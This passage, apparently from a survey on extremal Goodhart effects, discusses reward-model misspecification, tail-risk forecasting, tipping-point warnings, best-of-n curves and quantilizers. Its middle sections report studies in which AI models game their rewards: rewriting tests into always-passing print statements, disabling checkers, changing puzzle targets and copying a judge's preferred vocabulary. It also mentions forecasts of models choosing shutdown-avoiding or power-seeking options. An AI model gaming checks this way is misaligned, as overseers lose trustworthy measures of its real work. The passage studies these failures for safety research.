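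The proof uses a simplified model with a single prompt and covers only a limited amount of training. It limits how probable the mistaken answers can be at the start, and this limit shrinks exponentially with training time. In the simplest units, training for two units of time instead of one makes the limit about 22,000 times smaller. A mistake that is provably harmless under moderate optimization can therefore lose that guarantee under stronger optimization, even though the mistake itself hasn't changed.

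Some of the trouble comes from fitting the reward model to the starting model's answers instead of the optimized model's. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted this way is an inconsistent estimate of the one needed for the optimized model, so more data of the same kind won't necessarily bring it closer. The paper's method refits the reward model during training, giving more weight to old examples that the current model has become more likely to write. An approximate version that refits only periodically improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks.

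Reweighting can help with model insufficiency. If the true relation is a gentle curve, a straight line fitted mostly to the upper end of the data will be more accurate there. But reweighting can only use existing examples, so if the old data contain nothing above a, it can't give that region more weight.

### Knowing the mechanism

The argument from identical data doesn't rule out predicting the change from other knowledge. An engineer can learn from the manufacturer that a wind gauge fails at high speeds, without testing it in a gale. In the recommendation system with a shared budget, a plot of G against M shows no sign of the change before M = 10, but a designer who knows the size of the budget and how much of it is already in use can calculate the turning point in advance.

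In these cases, evidence other than past values of M and G, such as bench tests, physics or accounts of a firm's resources, can make one hypothesis about the extreme more likely than another before anyone approaches a. The engineer and the designer still have to assume that the mechanism they know about keeps working the same way and that no other limit takes effect first. A designer who knew the budget but didn't know that users leave once a feed becomes too repetitive would calculate the wrong turning point.

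Prior probabilities have the same weakness because they may leave out the disaster that matters, as Demski and Garrabrant warned. Results that show no problem in the ordinary range don't reveal the omission, since a possibility nobody thought of may predict the same results.

### Testing extreme cases on purpose

A single observation above a can be more informative than any number of observations below it. Suppose one hypothesis is that G = M throughout and the other is that G = 10 − M above 5. At M = 8, they predict goal values of 8 and 2, so even a rough measurement of the goal there would decide between them.

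When the measure is easy to compute but the goal is hard to check, a tester can focus the goal checks on the cases that selection would choose. To test best-of-10,000, the tester can run it 1,000 times and check only the 1,000 winners. This means drawing and scoring ten million cases, but finding no failures limits the failure rate among winners to 0.3%. Random testing needed 584,000 goal checks to give a weaker assurance.

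A test at extreme values is safe only if producing the extreme case does no harm in itself. People can read a language model's answer before anyone acts on it, but an economist can't try out an extreme interest rate without affecting borrowers. The tester must also be able to judge whether extreme cases meet the goal, which may be hard when a model's answers are unusually long, technical or persuasive. The test covers the amount of optimization that the tester applied, so a weaker test gives little evidence about choosing the highest-scoring answer out of a million.

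If the goal is too hard to check directly, a second measure can be checked instead. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests optimizing one measure and using another, with an independent error, to estimate the true value of the option that scores highest. This is why people set aside test data. But the errors must also be independent at extreme values, and that can't be confirmed from ordinary cases. For example, two reward models trained on the same human judgements may both have learned that longer answers are better, and both would then overrate a very long one.

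A common rule for choosing which answers people should compare can also make them less likely to see the comparisons that could reveal the change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a comparison is more informative when the two answers differ a lot in their features and the outcome is uncertain. The uncertainty term is P(1 − P), where P is the predicted chance that the first answer wins. It equals 0.25 when P = 0.5 but only about 0.01 when P = 0.99. If a reward model predicts that its top-scoring answer is almost certain to beat an ordinary one, the rule can give that comparison a low priority, even though a human judge might disagree with the prediction.

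*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a related training failure, in which an agent that did well in training pursues a proxy for the intended goal in new situations. Suppose the proxy and the goal call for different actions in only one training situation out of 10,000. An agent that follows the proxy loses very little reward on average, so training may end with the agent still following it. The paper proves that maximizing average reward permits this outcome, but that an agent close to optimal for minimax expected regret must avoid it.

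Regret is the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible performance. Minimax training tries to keep regret low on the worst mix of situations instead of the usual mix, so a situation that separates the proxy from the goal doesn't get less weight for being rare. The data will still be missing unless training can produce that situation and the developer can score the true goal in it.

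### Extrapolating the tail

The 3/n calculation uses only whether each test passed or failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by also measuring how close it came to failing. For each query, they estimate the probability that a language model responds with a specified undesirable behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A query that has never produced such a response may still have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, and these small chances show how the risk grows with the number of queries.

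Jones and colleagues rank the queries by this probability and look at the highest. If p is the probability that the query at a given rank produces the behaviour, they assume that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. They estimate this factor from the ten riskiest queries in the test set. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues use the Gumbel distribution.

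Suppose that the riskiest 1% of queries each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and that the riskiest 0.1% each have at least a one-in-100,000 chance. If p is this minimum chance, −log p falls from 13.8 to 11.5, which is 5/6 of its earlier value. Multiplying by 5/6 twice more gives 8.0 for the riskiest 0.001%, a chance of about one in 3,000. A developer expecting 100,000 queries should therefore plan for one with roughly that risk. An ordinary test with one response to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly not have produced the behaviour.

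Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest few, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The new method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of its misses must have been very large. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, which matters because underestimates give false reassurance.

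Using 900 queries to forecast 90,000 worked better, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model given various instructions would choose options that increased its power, avoided shutdown or copied it elsewhere. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But the questions were multiple-choice and may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended use.

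This is a useful answer to the weaker argument because it can forecast failures that don't appear in the test set. It assumes that the larger set of queries comes from the same distribution as the test set and that the upper tail keeps its shape. The experiments checked this over at most three orders of magnitude. Best-of-n fits the first assumption fairly well because it draws more answers from an unchanged model, but reinforcement learning doesn't, because it changes the model.

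The argument from identical data still applies to this method. A tail that keeps its shape up to 100,000 queries and then changes would give the same ten points on the graph as one that never changes. The method also requires someone to specify the bad behaviour beforehand, but the danger at extreme values may be one that nobody has thought of. Gao and colleagues likewise relied on a trend continuing when they extended curves fitted on best-of-1,000 to best-of-60,000.

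The main alternative is to search directly for inputs that cause a failure. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others because it looked in the wrong place. The first problem matters less for extremal Goodhart, because a strong optimizer may select a failure that is too rare to appear in ordinary use.

### Warning signs before a tipping point

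Some systems give a different kind of warning, because their fluctuations change before their average behaviour does. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviewed this idea for ecosystems, the climate, financial markets and diseases. A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change in conditions moves a system into a very different state. As many systems approach a tipping point, they recover more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down.

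One of their examples is a model of a harvested population, such as a fish stock. With X as the size of the population and c as the harvest rate, the population changes at a rate of

dX/dt = X(1 − X/10) − cX²/(X² + 1)

The first part is natural growth and the second is the catch. The harvest rate is the measure, and the long-run catch is the goal. The figures below are calculated at the point where growth and catch balance. The recovery rate is how fast a small disturbance dies away.

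| Harvest rate | Population | Long-run catch | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 1.96 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.43 | 0.19 |
| 2.6 | 5.0 | 2.50 | 0.04 |
| 2.61 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Raising the harvest rate increases the catch up to a rate of 2.6, but at 2.61 the population and the catch both collapse. The population then won't recover until the harvest rate falls below about 1.8. Before the collapse, data on harvest rates and catches alone would show little beyond diminishing returns, but the recovery rate has already dropped by 40% at a harvest rate of 2.

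This avoids the argument from identical data by adding another variable. A fish stock far from any threshold and one close to it may produce similar catches, but they respond differently to a bad season, so the two hypotheses no longer predict the same data below the threshold.

Nobody needs to disturb the system deliberately to see the effect, since natural disturbances will do. If a fraction α of each disturbance remains at the next observation, and the new disturbances have variance σ², the variance of the fluctuations is

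σ² / (1 − α²)

The variance is 1.3σ² when α is 0.5 and 5.3σ² when α is 0.9. Successive observations also become more alike as α increases, because each one retains more of the last. In simulations of the harvested population, Scheffer and colleagues found that the correlation between successive observations rose from 0.76 far from the threshold to 0.90 near it, and the standard deviation of the fluctuations rose from 0.016 to 0.091.

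The evidence from real systems was promising but limited. An analysis of eight past abrupt climate changes found a significant rise in this correlation before each one. But researchers had picked those eight periods because an abrupt change followed, so the analysis can't show how often the same signal appears when no such change follows. The variance of electrical activity in the brain can increase minutes before an epileptic seizure. In financial markets, volatility sometimes rises before a sudden change and sometimes falls.

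Scheffer and colleagues list several ways the signals can fail. A rare shock may push a system over the threshold before the system has come close to it, and a fast, permanent change in outside conditions also gives no warning. Detecting a rise in correlation may take a long series of observations, and a change in the disturbances themselves can hide the signal. Chance or an unrelated trend can cause a false alarm. Even a true signal doesn't show exactly when the change will come.

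Using these signals for extremal Goodhart assumes that the danger is a threshold of this kind, which the system approaches gradually. Many of the failures in this literature don't fit that assumption. Best-of-n draws its candidates independently, so there is no recovery to slow down. A wind gauge's readings don't fluctuate more just because the wind is nearing the speed at which they become false. The method suits optimization that pushes on a system with feedback, such as a fishery or an economy, slowly enough for people to watch how the system recovers.

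Where many similar systems exist, people can also learn from those that have already crossed a threshold. Scheffer and colleagues mention that researchers may be able to find the thresholds of lakes and rangelands by observing repeated collapses. This assumes that the next lake resembles the earlier ones. There is only one climate, so nobody can learn its thresholds that way.

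## Whether true performance declines gradually or abruptly in experiments

Researchers who train AI systems rarely get a warning like the slow recovery of a fishery near its tipping point. Instead, they train or select systems under different amounts of optimization pressure and record both the measure and true performance for each. In one 2022 study that did this, true performance sometimes dropped suddenly, while in another from the same year it followed curves smooth enough to extrapolate.

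### Sudden drops in simulated environments

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed measures, each paired with a known goal. Four measures gave part of the goal the wrong weight, four replaced it with a different quantity, and one covered only part of the road network. To increase optimization pressure, they mainly trained larger neural networks, with parameter counts spanning two to four orders of magnitude.

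True performance fell as the networks grew for five of the nine measures. The drop was abrupt for four of these, three in the traffic simulation and one in the pandemic simulation. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition.

In one well-known experiment, cars join a highway from a ramp, and an agent controls some of the cars. The goal includes a short average commute, but the measure is average speed. Agents with smaller networks let the ramp cars merge, which slows highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stop the cars on the ramp so that highway traffic never has to slow down.

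Some invented speeds show why the measure rewards this. Suppose there are ten cars, nine on the highway and one on the ramp, and the road ahead is 2,400 metres long. If the ramp car merges, all ten average 24 metres per second and take 100 seconds. If it stays put, the other nine travel at 30 metres per second and take 80 seconds. The average speed is then

(9 × 30 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 27 metres per second

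The average speed has gone up by 12.5%. The nine drivers save 180 seconds between them, so once the tenth has been stuck for about three minutes longer than a normal trip takes, the average commute is worse than before. A stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, but its wait keeps adding to the average commute. At these speeds, blocking the ramp raises the average speed whenever fewer than one car in five is on it.

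The larger networks found a different strategy, while the relation between traffic, speed and commuting time stayed the same. Pan and colleagues report that the measure rose rapidly at the transition, which suggests that somewhat smaller networks would also have scored better by blocking the ramp, but didn't learn to do so in training. If every network had used the highest-scoring strategy available to it, the measure would have changed smoothly when the strategy switched, and only true performance would have changed abruptly.

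This case is also less surprising than it first seems, because checking a few runs against the goal would have given a reason to distrust average speed. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between measure and goal over 30 simulated runs, once for an agent less than 1% of the way through training and once for the trained agent with the highest measure. The correlations were mostly positive, and somewhat lower after training, but in this merging case the correlation was negative.

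The pandemic case is a better example of extremal Goodhart. Its measure covered public health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many patients needed intensive care. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but the public could see little reason for the rules when they were imposed. True performance fell abruptly even though the measure and the goal were positively correlated in this case.

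Blood sugar control was the one case of a gradual decline. The larger networks took the same strategy further by giving more insulin. This reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar in the simulation, but the goal was to minimize what the patient would pay. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit would save enough to buy about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment cost more than it saved.

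Whether a measure does harm can depend on how the experimenter increases optimization pressure. In Riverraid, a measure that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as networks grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, true performance rose with the measure at first and then fell.

They also tested whether software could identify the harmful agents without access to the goal. Their detectors compared each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent, which people had checked and found acceptable. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problematic agent looks more anomalous than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing scores 50%. Each of the three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, and in the merging case they scored 53%, 55% and 71%. The highest score on the pandemic task was 88%,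 but that task had only six problematic agents and seven acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs, so each pair changes the score by 2.4 percentage points. The detectors examine already trained agents, so even a perfect detector would catch a drop only after it had happened.

### Smooth curves in language models

The curves that Gao and colleagues found look very different. They optimized language models against small reward models and scored the results with their gold reward model. The goal G is the average gold score, counted from 0 for the starting model and expressed in standard deviations. They measured pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these formulas fitted well:

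- Best-of-n: G = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. With best-of-n, the slope of G is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

d = α/(2β)

and G is then α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Both curves eventually return to the starting level, best-of-n at four times the KL divergence of its peak and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. The second formula can't be right for very small d, since its slope there is infinite.

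With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.249 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.250 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit the results when they later tested up to n = 60,000. They call this a true advance prediction, but they don't make that claim for reinforcement learning.

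The prediction is more impressive if G had not yet started to fall by n = 1,000, as in the table. An experimenter would then have seen only diminishing returns, and the formula would have predicted a 7% fall from the peak before anyone had observed a decline. But if β is more than about 0.206 times α, the peak comes before n = 1,000 and the prediction only continues a decline already under way. The paper's text doesn't specify which reward models had passed their peak by then. β decreased smoothly as reward models got larger, so the smallest ones would tend to peak first. In either case, the data must have curved enough to suggest a formula with a downward term, and the test extended d by only 30%. A curve that rose in the same way and then levelled off would have matched the table's first three rows almost as well.

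Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they found no explicit law for it. It also says that other researchers have found a similar rise and fall in true performance with training methods that use no separate reward model.

The size of the language model mattered much less in Gao and colleagues' experiments than network size did in Pan and colleagues' experiments. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but true performance peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This evidence is weak because they tested only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might no longer hold once models become capable enough to manipulate the measure deliberately.

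### Why they blamed extremal Goodhart

Gao and colleagues reached their explanation partly by elimination. With a normal goal and independent normal errors, G would have kept rising with the measure, only more slowly. G fell in their experiments, so something else had to be involved. They expected it to be mainly extremal Goodhart, as when a reward model overrates very long answers, and attribute most of the β term to it. They attribute the linear term, α, to the regressional effect, which accounts for the slower rise. The measure grows roughly in proportion to d, so the amount by which its slope exceeds α shows how much of the optimization goes into selecting noise.

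Their proof doesn't fully rule out noise as the cause of the fall. It covers a normally distributed goal with noise that is either normal or confined to a narrow range, and they acknowledge that other kinds of noise could also explain the fall. With the once-in-a-thousand error of 10, for example, the average goal value rises from 0 to 2.27 for best-of-100, then falls to 1.37 for best-of-1,000. Heavy-tailed errors can also produce a rise and fall, though tests of two open reward models found no clear sign of heavy tails.

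A fall below the starting level would distinguish the two explanations, because an error that is independent of the goal can't push the average that low. The formula predicts such a fall, and Gao and colleagues write that it implies an unbounded loss in the limit. But with the constants in the table, best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples per prompt before true performance fell back to zero. The claim of unbounded loss therefore assumes that the formula holds far beyond the best-of-n data.

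Best-of-n only picks among answers the language model already writes, so the decline in true performance can't come from a newly learned strategy. Either the relation between score and quality is different among the top-scoring answers, or rare errors fill the top places.

### A smooth curve can hide a sharp change

Smooth best-of-n curves also don't show that the underlying relation changes smoothly. Since the winner's rank u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the average goal under best-of-n is

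average over u between 0 and 1 of G(u) × n·uⁿ⁻¹

Raising n moves the weight towards the top ranks little by little, and this blurs any jump in G(u).

Plotted against n, the average of G can rise and fall gradually even when G itself drops abruptly. In an extreme example, G equals u for the lower 99% of answers and is 0 for the top 1%. Its average rises from 0.49 at n = 1 to 0.81 at n = 10, then falls to 0.71 at n = 30, 0.36 at n = 100 and 0.05 at n = 300.

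In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the measure equal to the goal except among the top-scoring answers, where the goal fell as the measure rose. They had deliberately built in an abrupt change in the relationship between the two, but best-of-n still produced the familiar smooth rise and fall in true performance. To find the break, an investigator would have to plot the goal against the score of individual answers, with enough answers near the top.

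Another experiment used trained reward models, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true performance rose and then fell. In others, optimizing the measure reduced true performance from the start, so it was best not to optimize at all.

Averaging over prompts smooths the curve further. Gao and colleagues give the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The winner at n = 10 is a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48; at n = 100 it is a tornado, with −0.34; and at n = 30,000 it is a pothole, with 0.55. The measure rose throughout. The gold score for a single prompt can therefore jump in both directions even where the average shows a trend. The gold model is itself only a stand-in for human judgement, and here it scores the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's usual answer.

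Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes for the average goal as pressure increases: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their main theorem states that best-of-n and similar methods never produce more than one turning point for any bounded, nonnegative goal, but this is too general. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if it ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top ten-thousandth, and 0 otherwise. The average goal is 0.40 for a single draw, 0.60 for best-of-3, 0.01 for best-of-50 and 0.63 for best-of-10,000, so it turns twice. The theorem's conclusion does hold if the goal changes direction at most once as rank increases. That is plausible for many reward models, but a developer whose data cover only ordinary ranks can't confirm it, and so can't assume that a decline will continue or that a peak is the only one.

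### New strategies and spreading exploits

Reinforcement learning can also lead a model to write answers it hardly ever wrote before. Most of the recent experiments train models to write code and use automated tests as the measure. A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score without doing the intended task, for example by altering the tests.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small language models write access to the function that tests their solutions, but did not prompt them to use it. Both models went through the same three phases during training across five random seeds.

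1. For about the first ten steps, many attempts rewrote the tests but failed. The new tests still checked specific results, and the model's own code couldn't produce them.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly went back to attempting the problems, with little success.
3. After about step 25, rewriting returned in a different form. The models replaced the checks with print statements, which always pass, and this soon dominated.

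By the end of training, one model hacked the tests in 99.9% of attempts and the other in 78.9%. When Wu and Tang removed the write access, the models solved 1.2% and 1.9% of problems respectively, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for the same models trained without access.

The strategy changed between the phases while the tests stayed the same, and print statements would have earned full marks from the first step. The trend in the old strategy therefore gave little information about the new one. Someone who compared step 20 with step 5 would have concluded that hacking was going away.

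Wu and Tang attribute the return of hacking to too few rewards earned honestly. With easier problems, one of the two models never returned to hacking. When they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, hacking returned sooner, and tighter limits made it return sooner still.

The training method helps to explain this. It samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces each answer according to how far its reward lies above the group's average, in standard deviations. If a share p of the group earns the full reward and the rest all earn the same lower reward, each successful answer gets a push of

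√((1 − p)/p)

In a group of 16 attempts, each success gets a push of 1 if half the group succeeds, and a lone success gets a push of 3.9. A hack that is the only success on a problem no honest attempt can solve therefore gets almost four times the push it would get if half the group had succeeded.

Once an exploit works, it can spread quickly without any change in the process. Suppose an exploit starts in 0.1% of answers and its odds double every five steps. It appears in 3% of answers at step 25, 51% at step 50 and 97% at step 75. A chart of test results would show almost nothing for the first 25 steps and then a sharp change, although the odds grew at the same rate throughout. Someone who knows the exploit and can count it while it is rare can predict this kind of abrupt decline.

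Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied such spreading by planting exploits. They trained a model on scores from another language model acting as a judge, and added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They therefore knew the measure's error exactly, and it stayed the same throughout.

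Hacking took hold in six of the eight combinations of feature and task tested, starting between steps 68 and 478, and never appeared in the other two. The paper describes its emergence as gradual rather than abrupt, and the estimates of when it began span a few steps in some runs and over 140 in one. But in nearly all the runs, the feature became much more common over the next 100 steps. The exception was a strict format that the model could produce only 66% of the time even when asked to.

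When hacking began depended on how closely the feature was associated with good answers early on, which Wang and colleagues calculated from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Hacking began between steps 68 and 116 in runs where good answers were about as likely as bad ones to have the feature, or slightly more so. It began after step 450 where the odds of finding the feature in a good answer were only about half the odds for a bad one. This early measurement is useful for forecasting when hacking will begin, though the evidence comes from six runs and the forecaster has to know which feature to look for.

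A model's earlier training can matter as much as the optimization. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models solve an arithmetic puzzle by editing one file and can cheat by editing either that file or the one that checks it. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. Several of these models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one ended with a cheating rate above 96%.

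The models also cheated in different ways. A model that had seen the examples disabled the check, as the examples did, so cheating spread through an exploit it had already learned. A model that learned to cheat without the examples changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. As cheating spread, success at the real puzzle levelled off in some models and fell in others. A forecaster who had seen only the resistant models before fine-tuning would have had no reason to expect the cheating or its effect on performance.

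True performance can also start to fall almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a model that was learning legal reasoning. Its accuracy on 84 test questions was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45 of 476. The measure hardly changed between the first two checks. By the end of training, the model wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points. Three checks on so few questions can't show whether the early decline was smooth, but it clearly began before scores became extreme.

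The KL divergence at step 45 was 0.007 nats. If this were measured over whole answers, the chance of a correct answer could have changed by at most about 6 percentage points since the start of training. The figure is therefore probably a per-token average and not comparable with the figures from Gao and colleagues.

Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a measure may already be badly wrong near the start of optimization. In one production system, a short edit to the prompt exploited an existing error in an automated judge by copying its preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

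### Forecasts from earlier or smaller runs

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) questioned a model during training to look for early signs of a decline in true performance. The measure was success on an incomplete set of programming tests with three known loopholes, and the goal was success on a complete set. Success on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while success on the incomplete tests rose to 86%.

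At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, and whether and why the tests would accept it. Other language models graded the answers. The share of solutions for which the model answered all three questions well passed 35% near step 124. Sustained hacking, which they define as at least a quarter of solutions being hacks in two consecutive checks, began near step 164.

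The answers provided information about later hacking that the current hacking rate did not. Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but scored high on the questions reached an average hacking rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints that already hacked 15–30% of the time but scored low.

The signal came too late to warn of the first decline in performance, though, because success on the complete tests had peaked about 24 steps before the signal crossed the threshold. Solutions that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones also became more common before outright hacking did. True performance had therefore begun to decline before the abrupt part of the failure, and someone who monitored only for obvious cheating would have missed this. Beigi and colleagues identified the 35% threshold only after the runs were complete, although they report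 the same order of events at nearby thresholds.

They also found that a fall in hacking gives little assurance that the problem is solved. When they switched a hacking model to the complete tests, its hacking rate dropped from 40% to 3%, but its answers to the questions hardly changed. After they restored the incomplete tests, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. When they instead closed two of the three loopholes, hacking shifted to the third.

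*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tries to predict the onset of hacking before a training run begins. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempted solutions are hacks. The dataset contains 325 runs on programming problems, with over 19 million attempts. One loophole lets a model write its own tests, and another lets it hard-code the answers to the examples shown in the problem.

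Their simulator replaces the language model's billions of parameters with three probabilities for each problem: that the next attempt is correct, a hack or something else. At every step, it draws attempts using these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities according to which attempts earned more reward than the group's average. It also learns how much a hack on one problem raises the chance of hacks on others. To predict a new run, Deng and colleagues measure the three probabilities before training and simulate the run 100 times.

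They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict runs of a model with 4 billion. The eight target set-ups differed in learning rate, problem order and number of attempts per problem. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Five real runs of each target set-up gave a worse estimate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies so much between runs.

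One of the eight errors is exactly zero, both for the simulator and for the real runs. Deng and colleagues assign the final step to any run that never reaches onset, so hacking probably rarely took over before training ended in that set-up. Excluding that set-up, the average error is 12.9%, which is still good.

Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacks more often before training doesn't always reach onset sooner. The common practice of starting with easy problems made onset earlier, perhaps because it leaves hard problems, which have few honest solutions, until late in training. More attempts per problem also made onset earlier, since they give a rare hack more chances to occur. The researchers used the simulator to choose four problem orders, which delayed onset in real training by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders.

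This is good evidence that an abrupt takeover can be forecast from runs with smaller models, but it only covers the spread of a known exploit. The small-model runs used the same pool of problems with the same loophole open, hacking occurred in them, and the researchers could label it. They fitted the simulator separately for each loophole and didn't test whether a fit to one could predict hacking through the other.

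None of these experiments followed the training of a frontier model. The closest evidence is an August 2026 Anthropic report, which Deng and colleagues cite for the observation that hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than they could be filtered or fixed. This observation concerns how often new exploits appear in large-scale training, and it gives little evidence about whether the resulting decline is gradual or abrupt. It does suggest that forecasts limited to known exploits will miss a growing share of the problem.

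Results from weaker optimization have therefore helped predict how an average curve continues slightly beyond its data and when an exploit already present in earlier runs will spread. They have not yet revealed an exploit missing from those runs. If Deng and colleagues' simulator had been trained only on small traffic controllers that always let cars merge, it would have had no examples of a blocked ramp and could not have estimated how quickly that strategy would spread. A stronger test would fit the simulator to runs with one loophole and use it to predict when hacking would begin through another that nobody had labelled.

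## Whether limiting optimization keeps a measure reliable

Nobody can predict an exploit that hasn't appeared in earlier runs, but an optimizer is less likely to find one if it stays in familiar conditions. Several methods therefore start from a trusted distribution, such as the actions a competent person would take or the answers a language model writes before optimization, and limit how far the optimizer can move from it. These methods have the same aim as Manheim's advice to go slowly in unfamiliar conditions, but they come with mathematical guarantees.

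### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

A maximizer picks the action that scores highest on a measure, while a quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in a paper for a 2016 workshop, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her paper. With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the trusted distribution. As q approaches 0, it behaves more like a maximizer.

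Suppose the trusted distribution takes action a with probability p(a). The quantilizer drops everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest, so it takes a with probability p(a)/q if a is in the top fraction and never takes it otherwise. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ sum over a of (p(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under the trusted distribution

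With q = 0.01, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If that distribution represents a competent person who makes a million-dollar mistake once in 100,000 decisions, the person's expected harm is $10 per decision, and the quantilizer's is at most $1,000.

The measure doesn't appear in this bound, so the bound holds whether the error is heavy-tailed, depends on the goal or comes from a change of regime. Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this guarantee. To guarantee the bound for every possible kind of harm, a strategy must make no action more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, and it gets the highest average score within that cap by raising the probability of the best-scoring actions to the limit. Best-of-100 satisfies the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, but if scores are normally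 distributed, its average score is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for the quantilizer.

A quantilizer that keeps the top 1 in 109 cases can make the once-in-a-thousand error of 10 at most 109 times as common, or about 11%. The error occurs in 11% of the cases it keeps, so the bound can be close to the true figure. The average goal value is then near its peak, but it is almost zero if the quantilizer keeps only the top 1 in 969. To choose q well, a designer therefore needs some idea of how often serious mistakes occur in the trusted distribution.

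The guarantee is also weak if those mistakes are common. When 1% of trusted actions are harmful and q = 0.01, the bound allows every selected action to be harmful. *When to use quantilization* argues that designers may forget some possible failures when they write a measure, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make. The measure then penalizes the common mistakes, while the cap limits the rare ones.

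Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes three separate choices, a harm that requires three particular actions in a row can become a million times as likely as under the trusted distribution. If each action does its own harm regardless of the others, the expected total is still at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes, in which each action affects the situation the agent faces next. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a quantilizing policy, but it assumes that costs are independent.

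An agent told to do well enough might also build a maximizer to do the job for it. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if building a maximizer is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. But quantilizers also perform poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores, so they still depend on a suitable trusted distribution.

### What KL and chi-squared limits allow

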